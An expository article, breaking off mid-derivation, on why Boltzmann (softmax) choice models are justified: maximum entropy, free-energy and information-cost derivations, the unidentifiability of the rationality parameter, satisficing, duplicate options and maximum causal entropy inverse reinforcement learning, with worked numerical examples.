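# Maximum-entropy and information-cost derivations of Boltzmann policies

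## The Boltzmann policy and what a justification of it would have to show

A Boltzmann policy chooses among actions at random, with the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. An agent following it takes the best action most often, a slightly worse one fairly often and a terrible one hardly ever. The policy is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who wrote the same formula in 1868 while studying gases. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce brought it into the study of choice in 1959. Economists call it the multinomial logit model and programmers call it softmax.

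In machine learning, the Boltzmann policy is the default model of imperfect choice. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) traces its use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards; in training language models on people's comparisons of model answers; and in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

Researchers have derived the Boltzmann policy from maximum entropy, from maximum causal entropy in sequences of choices, from a free-energy model of bounded rationality, from limits on information rate, and from control problems with a penalty on relative entropy. All five derivations produce an exponential, but they may not justify the same claim about agents, because they differ in what the exponential describes.

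### Utilities, policies and decision processes

A utility function U assigns each action a number U(a) that measures its desirability, averaged over its possible outcomes. A policy p gives each action a probability p(a), and its expected utility is the sum of p(a)U(a) over the actions. Textbooks often begin with deterministic policies. *Decision Processes*, a chapter on planning under uncertainty, defines a policy as a function from the agent's situation to an action. This is a reasonable starting point because expected utility is a weighted average of the values U(a), so it never exceeds the largest U(a). Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Making a random policy the unique optimum requires adding something to expected utility.

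The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes sequential choice as an interaction between an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent and responds with new situations and rewards. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The choice in state s then depends on Q(s,a), the expected total of present and future reward from taking action a there, usually with later rewards discounted.

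For a single choice, the Boltzmann policy is

$$p^*(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta U(a))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \exp(\beta U(b)).$$

In an MDP, Q(s,a) replaces U(a), and computing Q requires a separate recursion when the agent's later choices are also noisy. The normaliser Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. β is the rationality parameter, or inverse temperature. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches perfect maximisation.

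Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b cancels Z and gives the odds of a over b, exp(β(U(a) − U(b))). For a given β, these odds depend only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility does not change any probability. A third action does not affect the odds between the first two, a property that choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

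If three actions have utilities 3, 2 and 0, their exponentials at β = 1 are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to about 28.47. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The table shows the same three actions at other values of β. Its last column gives the entropy, which still needs a definition.

| β | Utility 3 | Utility 2 | Utility 0 | Mean utility | Entropy (nats) |
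|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 2.303 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 2.635 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 2.875 | 0.380 |

### What the Boltzmann policy maximises

Entropy is Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution:

$$H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0, and a uniform policy over n actions has the most possible, log n. A companion quantity, relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

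$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

D(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Substituting x = q(a)/p(a), multiplying by p(a) and summing over the actions with p(a) > 0 gives −D(p‖q) on the left and at most 1 − 1 = 0 on the right.

The central result is that the Boltzmann policy, and no other, maximises expected utility plus (1/β) times entropy, for any β above zero. Taking logarithms in the definition of p* gives U(a) = (1/β)(log p*(a) + log Z). Substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy p:

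$$\sum_a p(a)U(a)+\frac1\beta H(p)=\frac1\beta\log Z-\frac1\beta D(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second is a penalty that vanishes only at p = p*. Therefore p* is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly the penalty.

In the running example, the Boltzmann policy has a mean utility of 2.635 and an entropy of 0.714, which sum to log Z = 3.349. Always taking the best action gives 3 + 0 = 3, which is 0.349 below log Z. Choosing uniformly gives 1.667 + 1.099, or about 2.765, which is 0.584 below log Z. Each shortfall equals the relative entropy of that policy with respect to the Boltzmann policy.

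A more general version starts from a reference policy p₀, a default from which deviation is costly. The agent maximises expected utility minus (1/β)D(p‖p₀), a quantity that goes by the name of free energy in this literature. The same substitution shows that the unique maximiser is

$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\exp(\beta U(a))}{\sum_b p_0(b)\exp(\beta U(b))}.$$

If p₀ is uniform, D(p‖p₀) equals log n − H(p), which gives the earlier result with a constant subtracted. If p₀ can be any policy, including one far from uniform, the action probabilities need not follow the order of the utilities. For example, an agent might by default take the worst of the three actions 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. At β = 1 it takes the best action with probability 0.566, the second best with 0.208 and the worst with 0.226, so it takes the worst action more often than the second best.

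### Two constrained problems with one answer

The sum of utility and entropy, with entropy weighted by 1/β, looks odd as an objective because it adds two unlike quantities. Two more natural problems also yield the Boltzmann policy.

By the identity, any rival policy has a lower total than p*, and this solves both problems. One is to maximize entropy with mean utility fixed at the value that p* attains. A rival with the same mean utility must have less entropy, since its total is lower. The other is to maximize mean utility with entropy fixed at that of p*, and there a rival with the same entropy must have lower mean utility.

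The target determines β. As β rises from zero, mean utility increases continuously from the plain average of the utilities towards their maximum, while entropy falls. In the running example, a mean utility of 2.635 therefore gives β = 1, as does an entropy of 0.714. The match fails only for an agent that does worse than chance, with a mean utility below 1.667. Such an agent has a negative β, which favours bad actions, and maximising utility under an entropy constraint never produces a negative β.

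### The observer's problem and the agent's problem

Fixing the mean and maximising entropy suits the observer's problem, which is to assign probabilities to an agent's actions from limited knowledge. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the general answer in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. The observer should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Jaynes offered this as a rule of inference, and its justification does not depend on experiment. An observer who knows only that an agent's mean utility is 2.635 should expect the three actions with probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The agent would have the same mean if it took the best action about 88% of the time, the worst one otherwise, and never the middle one. The observer's forecast would then be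 wrong about the frequencies, but it would still be the right forecast to make from the mean alone.

Fixing the entropy and maximising utility suits someone who is acting. The agent's problem is what to do when information or computation is costly to it, and we can learn something about the agent from the solution. If each nat of precision really lowers the agent's utility by one unit, choosing at random with those probabilities is the best it can do. An agent with the 88% habit would then be making a mistake or facing some other cost.

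Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that physicists have long read the Boltzmann distribution either as maximising entropy at a given energy or as minimising energy at a given entropy. In their account, the first reading is a principle for estimation and the second is a principle for bounded rational choice. Neither the formula alone nor a good fit to observed frequencies can show which reading a derivation has justified, because both predict the same frequencies.

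The two problems are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Ortega and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise U, unexpectedly runs out of resources, and has to act on whatever it has found so far. To an outsider, the agent looks as if it had been maximising utility minus a cost of deliberation. Ortega and Lee make the same point in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), where interrupted planning appears to an external observer to optimise the free energy. The cost term is the observer's description of a limit that the agent really has. So a derivation can be about the agent without assuming that the agent calculates an entropy.

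### Three standards for a derivation

A derivation that justifies Boltzmann models of real agents should describe a cost or a process in the agent. Jaynes's argument is not meant to do this. Mattsson and Weibull (2000) do so in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, where the decision maker must exert unpleasant effort to bring about a desired outcome, and one particular form of the disutility of that effort yields the logit rule. It also matters which process a derivation describes, because random-looking choice can come from exploration, learning or error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann rationality as a model of an inability to optimise, and represents learning separately, by letting the agent's reward estimates converge to the true values.

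The derivation should also show why the policy must have the exponential form. Finding an objective that the Boltzmann policy maximises is not enough, because, as Ortega and colleagues remark, one can construct such an objective for any policy. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is even Boltzmann at β = 1 if the utility of each action is defined as log p(a). The exponential form restricts the policy only when the utilities are determined independently of the choices they are meant to explain, or when the same utilities have to account for choices from several different sets of actions.

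A cost of precision does not single out the exponential either. Suppose the agent in the running example maximises mean utility minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which also penalises concentration on one action. Its best policy is 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so it never takes the worst action, whereas a Boltzmann agent gives every action a positive probability. Information costs in general do not single out the exponential either. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, study agents who face a cost for the information they acquire before choosing. If Shannon entropy measures that cost, the agents' choices are logit. With a broader class of costs and a single given prior over states, their choices can match any model in which people maximise utility plus random noise. Experiments that offer only two options are even weaker evidence for the exponential.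 Pitis derives it from IIA and further axioms, but the proof needs at least three actions, since with two any increasing function of the utility difference satisfies IIA.

Third, the derivation should fix β, or at least tie it to something measurable, such as an agent's available time or memory. A derivation that leaves β free predicts a family of policies, and one must then be selected using data. This standard is the hardest of the three to meet because the data cannot fully determine which policy to select.

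### Why choices do not reveal β

In the Boltzmann formula, β appears only multiplied by U, so utilities of 30, 20 and 0 at β = 0.1 give the same probabilities as utilities of 3, 2 and 0 at β = 1. Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the scale of utility. A careful agent who cares little about the outcome can behave the same way as a careless agent who cares a lot. Pitis concludes that no set of axioms determines β, and that it is meaningless to speak of the right temperature until someone fixes the scale of reward.

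Learning more about the agent's values does not necessarily help. Suppose an observer of the running example also learns the total value of the three-way choice to the agent, which is 3.349 in utility and entropy combined. An equivalence that Ortega and colleagues work out for free energy also applies here. Utilities of about 3.17, 2.67 and 1.67 at β = 2 produce the same probabilities and the same total. Halving the gaps between the utilities offsets the doubled β, and adding a constant to each utility restores the total.

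In practice, researchers fix the scale by assumption. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate payoffs and rationality together from the play of two opponents who respond to each other with Boltzmann policies, but only after fixing the overall size of the payoff parameters. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature, 1/β, is wrong by the same factor. The relative importance of the payoff features can still be estimated, and in simulated games with 20 actions per player the error in it stayed low even when the assumed size was off by a factor of ten. That may be enough to predict behaviour in similar games, but it does not help determine how rational the players are.

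Reward-learning research more often takes β as known. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse and colleagues prove how much a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals about an agent's reward, and their theorem assumes β is given. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard training from human feedback also treats β as a single fixed number, which represents the overall noisiness of people's judgements.

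Psychiatric research on anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure in rewarding things, can fit a parameter that scales rewards instead of fitting β. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* uses a softmax without β and multiplies each outcome by a "sensitivity" parameter before the person learns from it. If learning starts from values of zero, halving the sensitivity halves every learned value, which has the same effect on choice as halving β. A patient who feels rewards half as strongly would then produce the same data as one who feels them fully but chooses more erratically, although a clinician would want to tell them apart.

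## Maximum entropy for a single choice: predicting an agent from its average performance

An observer who knows the utilities and the agent's average performance can use Jaynes's principle to calculate β, which choices alone do not reveal. In the running example, with actions worth 3, 2 and 0, a mean of 2.635 gave β = 1. Jaynes's principle extends the older principle of insufficient reason, under which an observer assigns equal probability to possibilities they have no grounds for telling apart.

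A counting argument helps explain why entropy is the quantity to maximise. An agent can score 264 over 100 choices by taking the best action 88 times and the worst 12 times, and about 10¹⁵ sequences of choices do this. It can also score 264 by taking the three actions 70, 27 and 3 times, and about 10²⁹ sequences do that. An observer who knows only the total, and who thought every sequence equally likely beforehand, should be highly confident that the frequencies are like the second set, which are close to the Boltzmann probabilities. The argument is weak because it assumes that every sequence is equally likely, while an agent with habits produces some sequences far more often than others. The two main defences of the maximum-entropy principle do not rely on this assumption.

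### The consistency argument

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson listed conditions that any reasonable method of turning partial information into probabilities should meet. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, restate them. Applied to actions, they are:

1. The method gives a single answer.
2. Relabelling the actions makes no difference.
3. If the actions fall into separate groups, the observer can work within each group or with the whole distribution and get the same result.
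4. If two systems are independent and the observer has separate information about each, treating them separately or jointly gives the same result.
5. With no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon's entropy satisfies all five. Others have since looked for a shorter list. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single common-sense principle is enough in a rather narrow setting.

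The dispute is mostly about the fourth condition. Suppose two agents in separate rooms each choose between a right and a wrong answer, and the observer knows only that each is right 80% of the time. Maximising Shannon entropy gives a 64% chance that both are right, 16% for each of the two ways in which only one is right, and 4% that both are wrong. These are the probabilities for independent agents. A rival method minimises the sum of the squared probabilities and gives 60%, 20%, 20% and zero. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, so the observer gets the same result for each agent whether the two are treated separately or jointly. But this method also predicts that the agents will never both be wrong, which is a strong claim when the observer has no information about how their choices are related.

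The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink reviewed the consistency arguments in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995). Uffink judged that the proofs of uniqueness were either flawed or dependent on unreasonably strong assumptions, and showed that a wider class of entropies, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, also satisfies the reasonable part of the conditions. As Jizba and Korbel present the result, an observer can maximise

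$$\left(\sum_a p(a)^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

for any fixed q above zero and meet all five conditions. As q approaches 1 this becomes equivalent to Shannon's entropy. At q = 2 it is the sum-of-squares method.

The value of q matters even for one agent making a single choice. When the actions have utilities of 3, 2 and 0 and the agent's mean utility is 2.635, the method with q = 2 gives them probabilities of 0.635, 0.365 and 0. This is not a Boltzmann policy, and it excludes the worst action even though the observer has learned nothing that rules that action out.

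Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to a step in Shore and Johnson's proof that assumes the joint distribution must be the product of the two separate ones. They object that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that the systems are uncorrelated. Recovering Shannon's entropy requires adding the product rule as a further condition, which they call strong system independence. They also give a case where maximising Shannon's entropy itself seems to introduce a correlation. For two quantum particles, it can predict entanglement when an unentangled state would fit the data equally well.

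Defenders of Shannon's entropy have two replies. The first comes from *Updating Probabilities* (Caticha and Giffin, 2006), which considers systems the observer knows to be independent and searches only among distributions that are already products. For identical systems, this still leaves a one-parameter family of entropies equivalent to Rényi's. But Caticha and Giffin want one entropy that works for every problem, and they prove that consistency across all independent systems leaves only the logarithmic form. The second reply is that the alternatives add information nobody has, as the method with q = 2 did for the two strangers. *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms..."* (2015) defends this position against the objection that the axioms do not apply to many complex systems.

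The first reply will persuade someone who wants an all-purpose method. It has less force against *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025), which advises practitioners to give up Shannon's entropy when a system is strongly correlated. Some agents do make correlated mistakes, such as people who copy one another or who all read the same misleading map. But an observer who suspects a correlation can add it as a constraint, and otherwise has little reason to predict one. So the product rule seems a sensible default for forecasting unconnected choices, but it is an extra assumption, and without it the consistency conditions do not imply a Boltzmann policy.

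### The forecasting game

The second defence uses a game between a forecaster and an opponent. The forecaster announces a probability q(a) for each action a. The opponent then picks any policy that fits what the forecaster knows, and an action is drawn from it. The forecaster loses −log q(a), called the log loss, where a is the action drawn. This loss is zero if the forecast gave that action probability 1, and infinite if it gave it probability 0. Up to a constant factor, it is also the length of the message needed to record the action in a code designed around the forecast.

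Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof that the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss when the known fact is an average. They trace the result back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. For a Boltzmann forecast, the loss from action a is

$$-\log p^*(a)=\log Z-\beta U(a).$$

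In the running example these losses are 0.349, 1.349 and 3.349. The expected loss is log Z minus β times the mean utility, or 3.349 − 2.635 = 0.714, for every policy the opponent is allowed to pick. No other forecast can guarantee an expected loss below 0.714, because if the opponent picks the Boltzmann policy, any other forecast has an expected loss of 0.714 plus the relative entropy between the Boltzmann policy and that forecast.

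Another forecast, 0.757, 0.182 and 0.061, has the same mean. Its expected loss is only 0.585 against an agent that never takes the middle action, but 0.798 against one that never takes the worst action, so its guarantee is worse than the Boltzmann forecast's.

This defence avoids the argument about correlations and makes clear what the observer gains, but the gain is limited. Because the Boltzmann forecast has the same expected loss against every permitted policy, an observer who uses it never benefits from an agent's regularities. The forecast also guards against an opponent who tries to be unpredictable, but most agents don't. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that all minimax methods have problems.

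The result also depends on using log loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that other loss functions lead to other entropies. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities, leads to the sum-of-squares method. With a mean of 2.635, an observer scored this way should announce 0.635, 0.365 and 0, the same forecast that q = 2 gave. Log loss is appropriate for designing codes and for gamblers who stake a share of their wealth on each bet. It also suits a researcher who fits a model by maximum likelihood, since maximising the likelihood of observed choices is the same as minimising their total log loss. Someone who has to prevent one dangerous action would care about different errors.

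Researchers also disagree about how maximum entropy fits with Bayesian updating, the usual method of revising probabilities in light of evidence. Grünwald and Dawid describe the two as incompatible and say that their own more general theory has the same problem. But Caticha and Giffin derive Bayes's rule as a special case of maximising relative entropy, by treating the data as a constraint. The disagreement is partly about which constraint a given set of data should impose.

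For choices made one after another, a sequential version of the game justifies the maximum-causal-entropy policy in the same way.

### From a shortfall to a Boltzmann policy

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the principle to robots that learn what people want. They interpret many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrating a task, comparing two robot movements and switching the robot off, as a choice from a set of options. They model each choice with a Boltzmann policy, which they justify in an appendix.

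The justification begins with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. Simon suggested that people with limited abilities do not look for the best option but take one that is good enough, meaning one above some threshold. Jeon and colleagues represent this by assuming that the person's mean reward falls short of the best by an amount ε:

$$\sum_a p(a)U(a)=\max_a U(a)-\varepsilon.$$

They then maximise entropy subject to this constraint, and the solution is a Boltzmann policy. For a given set of options with unequal rewards, each ε between zero and the largest possible shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. In the running example, ε = 0.365 gives β = 1, and any shortfall above the 1.333 of random choice gives a negative β. The limit is 3, for a person who always takes the worst action. (The paper's formula for this limit has the subtraction the wrong way round.)

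The theorem does not establish Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are "in fact equivalent", because Simon's threshold applies to each option the person accepts, while the theorem's constraint applies only to average performance.

Suppose a satisficer examines the three actions in random order and accepts the first one worth at least 2. It takes the best and middle actions half the time each and never takes the worst, so the mean value of its choices is 2.5. The maximum-entropy policy with that mean has β of about 0.75 and takes the best, middle and worst actions with probabilities 0.634, 0.299 and 0.067. An observer using that policy to predict the agent would wrongly expect it to take the worst action about once in 15 choices.

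The fit is much worse if one follows the appendix literally and sets the mean reward equal to the threshold. With a mean of 2, β is 0.23 and the policy takes the unacceptable action 22% of the time.

The two models also respond differently when the options change. If the middle action's value falls from 2 to 1.9, below the satisficer's threshold, the satisficer always takes the best action. A Boltzmann agent with β = 0.75 hardly reacts, and its probability of taking the best action rises from 0.634 to 0.648. If the middle action's value instead rises from 2 to 2.9, the satisficer chooses as before, but the β that matches its mean rises from 0.75 to about 1.94, which makes the agent look more careful.

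Jeon and colleagues show that a Boltzmann policy is a cautious forecast for an observer who knows the agent's average performance but not how it chooses. The forecast's expected log loss is 0.831 nats for the satisficer, and for any other agent with a mean of 2.5. An observer who also knew about the satisficer's threshold and random search could reduce this loss to 0.693 nats. Describing the agent as a satisficer already provides some of that information, but the derivation does not use it.

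### A fixed shortfall does not mean a fixed β

The correspondence between ε and β depends on the set of options. For several sets in which the best option is worth 3, the table gives the β implied by a shortfall of 0.365 and the shortfall implied by β = 1.

| Values of the options | β if ε = 0.365 | ε if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.365 |
| 3, 2 | 0.55 | 0.269 |
| 3, 0 | 0.66 | 0.142 |
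| 3, and ten options worth 2 | 2.86 | 0.786 |
| 3, 2.8, 2.5 | −3.2 | 0.193 |

The value is negative because choosing at random among options worth 3, 2.8 and 2.5 loses only 0.233 on average, so an agent that loses 0.365 must favour the worse options. If the options were worth 3 and 2.9, no policy could lose that much.

Applications usually do the opposite and hold β fixed while the options change. Jeon and colleagues describe β as a coefficient for how rational the person is, and write the same β for a comparison of two movements as for a demonstration, where the person implicitly chooses among all possible movements. If β has the same value in both, the person's expected shortfall must vary with the options, as the last column shows. A threshold set a fixed distance below the best option would not produce this pattern.

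A researcher who holds β fixed across problems can appeal to Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle if the known average shortfall covers the whole mixture of problems, with all the utilities on a common scale. The derivation from a separate satisficing level in each problem does not support the practice. Suppose an agent faces two problems equally often, a choice between 3 and 2 and a choice between 3 and 0, and the observer knows only that the shortfall averages 0.206 over both together. Maximising the total entropy under this single constraint gives β = 1 in both problems, with shortfalls of 0.269 in the first and 0.142 in the second.

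### How could an observer know the mean?

To calculate an agent's mean reward, an observer needs to know how much each action is worth to the agent, but in reward learning this is what the observer is trying to learn. The robot in Jeon and colleagues' framework uses the Boltzmann formula to infer the reward from a choice, so it cannot first have measured the average reward and derived β from it. The constraint is an assumption about people in general, and the robot's designer has to get it from somewhere else.

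In an experiment with known payoffs, the observer usually calculates the mean from a record of every choice, which also contains the frequency of each action. Fitting β to this record by maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method, gives a policy with exactly the observed mean, which is the same policy that maximum entropy gives. But the frequencies, unlike the mean alone, can show that this policy is wrong. Over 100 choices, the satisficer never takes the worst action, while a Boltzmann agent with the same mean would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding it for that long.

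Maximum entropy is more useful when the total is known and the individual choices are not. An employer might know a salesperson's yearly commission but not which customers the salesperson chose to call. Even then, the total describes past choices, and the principle needs an expected value. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that people usually set the expected value equal to the observed average, but that there are other ways to turn data into constraints. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory, and thinks the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating.

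The difference matters when there are few observations. In the running example, the average of 20 choices by a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 has a standard error of about 0.15. An average one standard error too low would give an estimate of β of about 0.7, and one standard error too high would give about 1.5. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), an earlier paper with the same title as Ferro and colleagues' guide, proposes carrying this uncertainty through the calculation. It illustrates the method with a three-sided die whose mean has been estimated from throws, and the result is a distribution over the three probabilities rather than a single set of values. The method accounts for sampling error but does not correct an observer's mistakes about the agent's utilities.

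### Duplicate options

An observer who knows the mean exactly still has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose the observer lists the action worth 2 twice, perhaps because it can be done with either hand. The agent's situation hasn't changed, but at β = 1 the two copies together have a probability of 0.412, up from 0.260 for the single action, and the best action's probability falls from 0.705 to 0.560.

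Listing an option twice still changes the prediction if the mean is held fixed instead of β. With a mean of 2.635 and four listed options, β rises to 1.37 and the best action has a probability of 0.657, compared with 0.705 when each option is listed once. Entropy counts the choice between the two copies as real uncertainty, so maximising it moves probability towards any option listed more than once. Shore and Johnson's conditions do not prevent this, because they take the list of options as given.

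The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 against Luce's theory of choice, and it later became known as the red bus/blue bus problem. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. A Boltzmann policy gives each of the three options a third, so the share of driving falls from a half to a third. But one would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. Pitis gives a modern version, in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability and the one different response gets 9%.

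One remedy is the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. The observer sorts similar options into groups, or nests. Within nest k, the agent follows a Boltzmann policy with its own rationality parameter βₖ. The nest as a whole has the value

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\beta_k}\log\sum_{a\in k}\exp(\beta_k U(a)),$$

and the agent chooses among nests with probability proportional to exp(μVₖ), where μ is the rationality parameter for that choice. If every βₖ equals μ, this is the ordinary Boltzmann policy. Raising βₖ above μ reduces the bonus that a nest gets for containing several options.

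In the running example, the two copies can go in one nest, with the other actions left on their own and μ = 1. When βₖ = 5 for the copies, their nest has a value of 2.139, only slightly more than one copy, and the best action has a probability of 0.679. As βₖ grows without limit, the probability returns to 0.705. The model therefore handles duplicates well if the observer knows which options are similar and how similar they are, but average performance does not provide that information.

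The other remedy is a reference measure, which gives each option a weight before the observer considers its value. Jeon and colleagues include one in their definition of entropy and call it a base measure. The weights multiply the exponentials in the maximum-entropy policy, just as the reference policy p₀ did earlier.

Giving each copy half the weight of an ordinary action produces probabilities of 0.705 for the best action, 0.130 for each copy and 0.035 for the worst. This is the sensible answer, but it violates IIA, because adding the second copy halves the first copy's weight and so doubles the odds of the best action over the first copy.

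A reference measure is hard to avoid when the options form a continuum. An observer predicting someone's arm movement could start with equal weights over joint angles or over hand positions. Equal changes in the angles do not move the hand equal distances, so the two starting points lead to different forecasts for the same mean reward. Maximum entropy does not determine which to use, so the observer has to supply the weights, whereas in models of costly attention the agent's own optimisation determines them. The weights are the probabilities the observer would give to the options at β = 0, when the agent's choices do not depend on reward.

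## Maximum causal entropy: predicting a sequence of decisions

An observer who does not know an agent's rewards cannot calculate its mean reward, but can often measure the features that the rewards depend on. For a taxi driver, these might be the miles driven on interstate highways, the miles driven on local roads and the number of left turns. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, any policy that matches the driver's mean for each feature also earns the driver's mean reward, whatever the weights are. The observer can therefore require a policy to earn that mean reward without knowing its value. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed this method, called feature matching, in 2004.

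*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that feature matching does not usually single out one policy, because many policies have the same average features. If the demonstrator (the agent under observation) is imperfect, there may be no optimal policy among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over whole routes with the highest entropy among those that match the features. This applies Jaynes's principle to routes instead of actions, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the route's features and θ lists their weights. The weights include the rationality parameter β, because choices determine only the product of β and the scale of reward.

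The alternative is to apply a Boltzmann policy at each junction, using the value of the best route from there. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The junction policy takes each first road half the time, so the route with its own first road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy over routes gives each route a third, which treats equally good routes equally but brings back the problem of duplicate options. If the two overlapping routes differ only by a trivial detour, their shared road is still taken two thirds of the time.

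Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The table includes maximum-margin planning, which looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes clearly better than any others.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log probability |
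|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann policy at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The gain over the junction policy is small for the single best guess and larger for the probabilities. But the maximum-entropy model covered only a set of reasonably good routes, so the test provides little evidence about how often drivers make bad mistakes. The researchers also treated the road network as deterministic, with every turn leading where the driver intends.

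### Why whole trajectories are the wrong unit when outcomes are random

The 2008 paper's approximation for random outcomes multiplies exp(θ·f) for each trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, by the probability of the random events along the way. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the problem with this approximation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using an example called RiskyPath that they simplified from Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can take a route that always leads to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the same reward and half the time to −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so a sensible agent avoids it.

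With β = 1 and no discounting, the certain route has a weight of e, or 2.718. The lucky shortcut has half that, 1.359, and the unlucky shortcut has a weight near zero. The approximation therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and is almost always lucky. No policy can produce this pattern, since half of all shortcuts end badly. Raising β does not change the prediction that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time.

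Discounting makes the prediction worse, because the certain route takes two steps and the shortcut takes one. If a reward on the second step counts for 0.9 of its value and β = 10, the predicted chance of the shortcut is 58%. This chance approaches 100% as β grows, so the formula gives more careful agents a higher chance of taking a gamble that loses 49.5 on average. In effect, the formula treats good luck as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of log 2, the negative logarithm of its probability.

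The error arises because the calculation searches over all distributions of trajectories, including ones in which the agent controls the coin. Holding the transition probabilities fixed removes this error but leaves a second one. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses. Suppose neither of an agent's two actions earns any reward, and one of them triggers a coin toss with no consequences. Maximising the entropy of the trajectory assigns that action a probability of two thirds, although the observer has no reason to think the agent prefers it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy".

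### Causal entropy

To remove the bonus, the observer has to count only the uncertainty in the agent's choices. What the observer conditions on also matters. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and each button switches on its own light. Anyone who sees the light knows which button the agent pressed, so the entropy of the press given the light is zero, even if the press was completely unpredictable beforehand.

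Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore use causally conditioned probability, an idea from the theory of communication channels with feedback. Each action depends only on the states and actions that came before it and on the current state:

$$P(A\,\|\,S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_t,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A‖S), which is the sum of the uncertainties about each action at the moment the agent takes it. In the button example, it is log 2 if both buttons are equally likely. Maximising causal entropy gives each of the two worthless actions a probability of one half.

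### Deriving the policy

Suppose the demonstrator makes T decisions, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's average feature totals, f̄. Write φ(s,a) for the features that action a adds in state s. If these features and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the solution does not need the earlier history, so we can write the policy as π_t(a|s). The problem is to maximise

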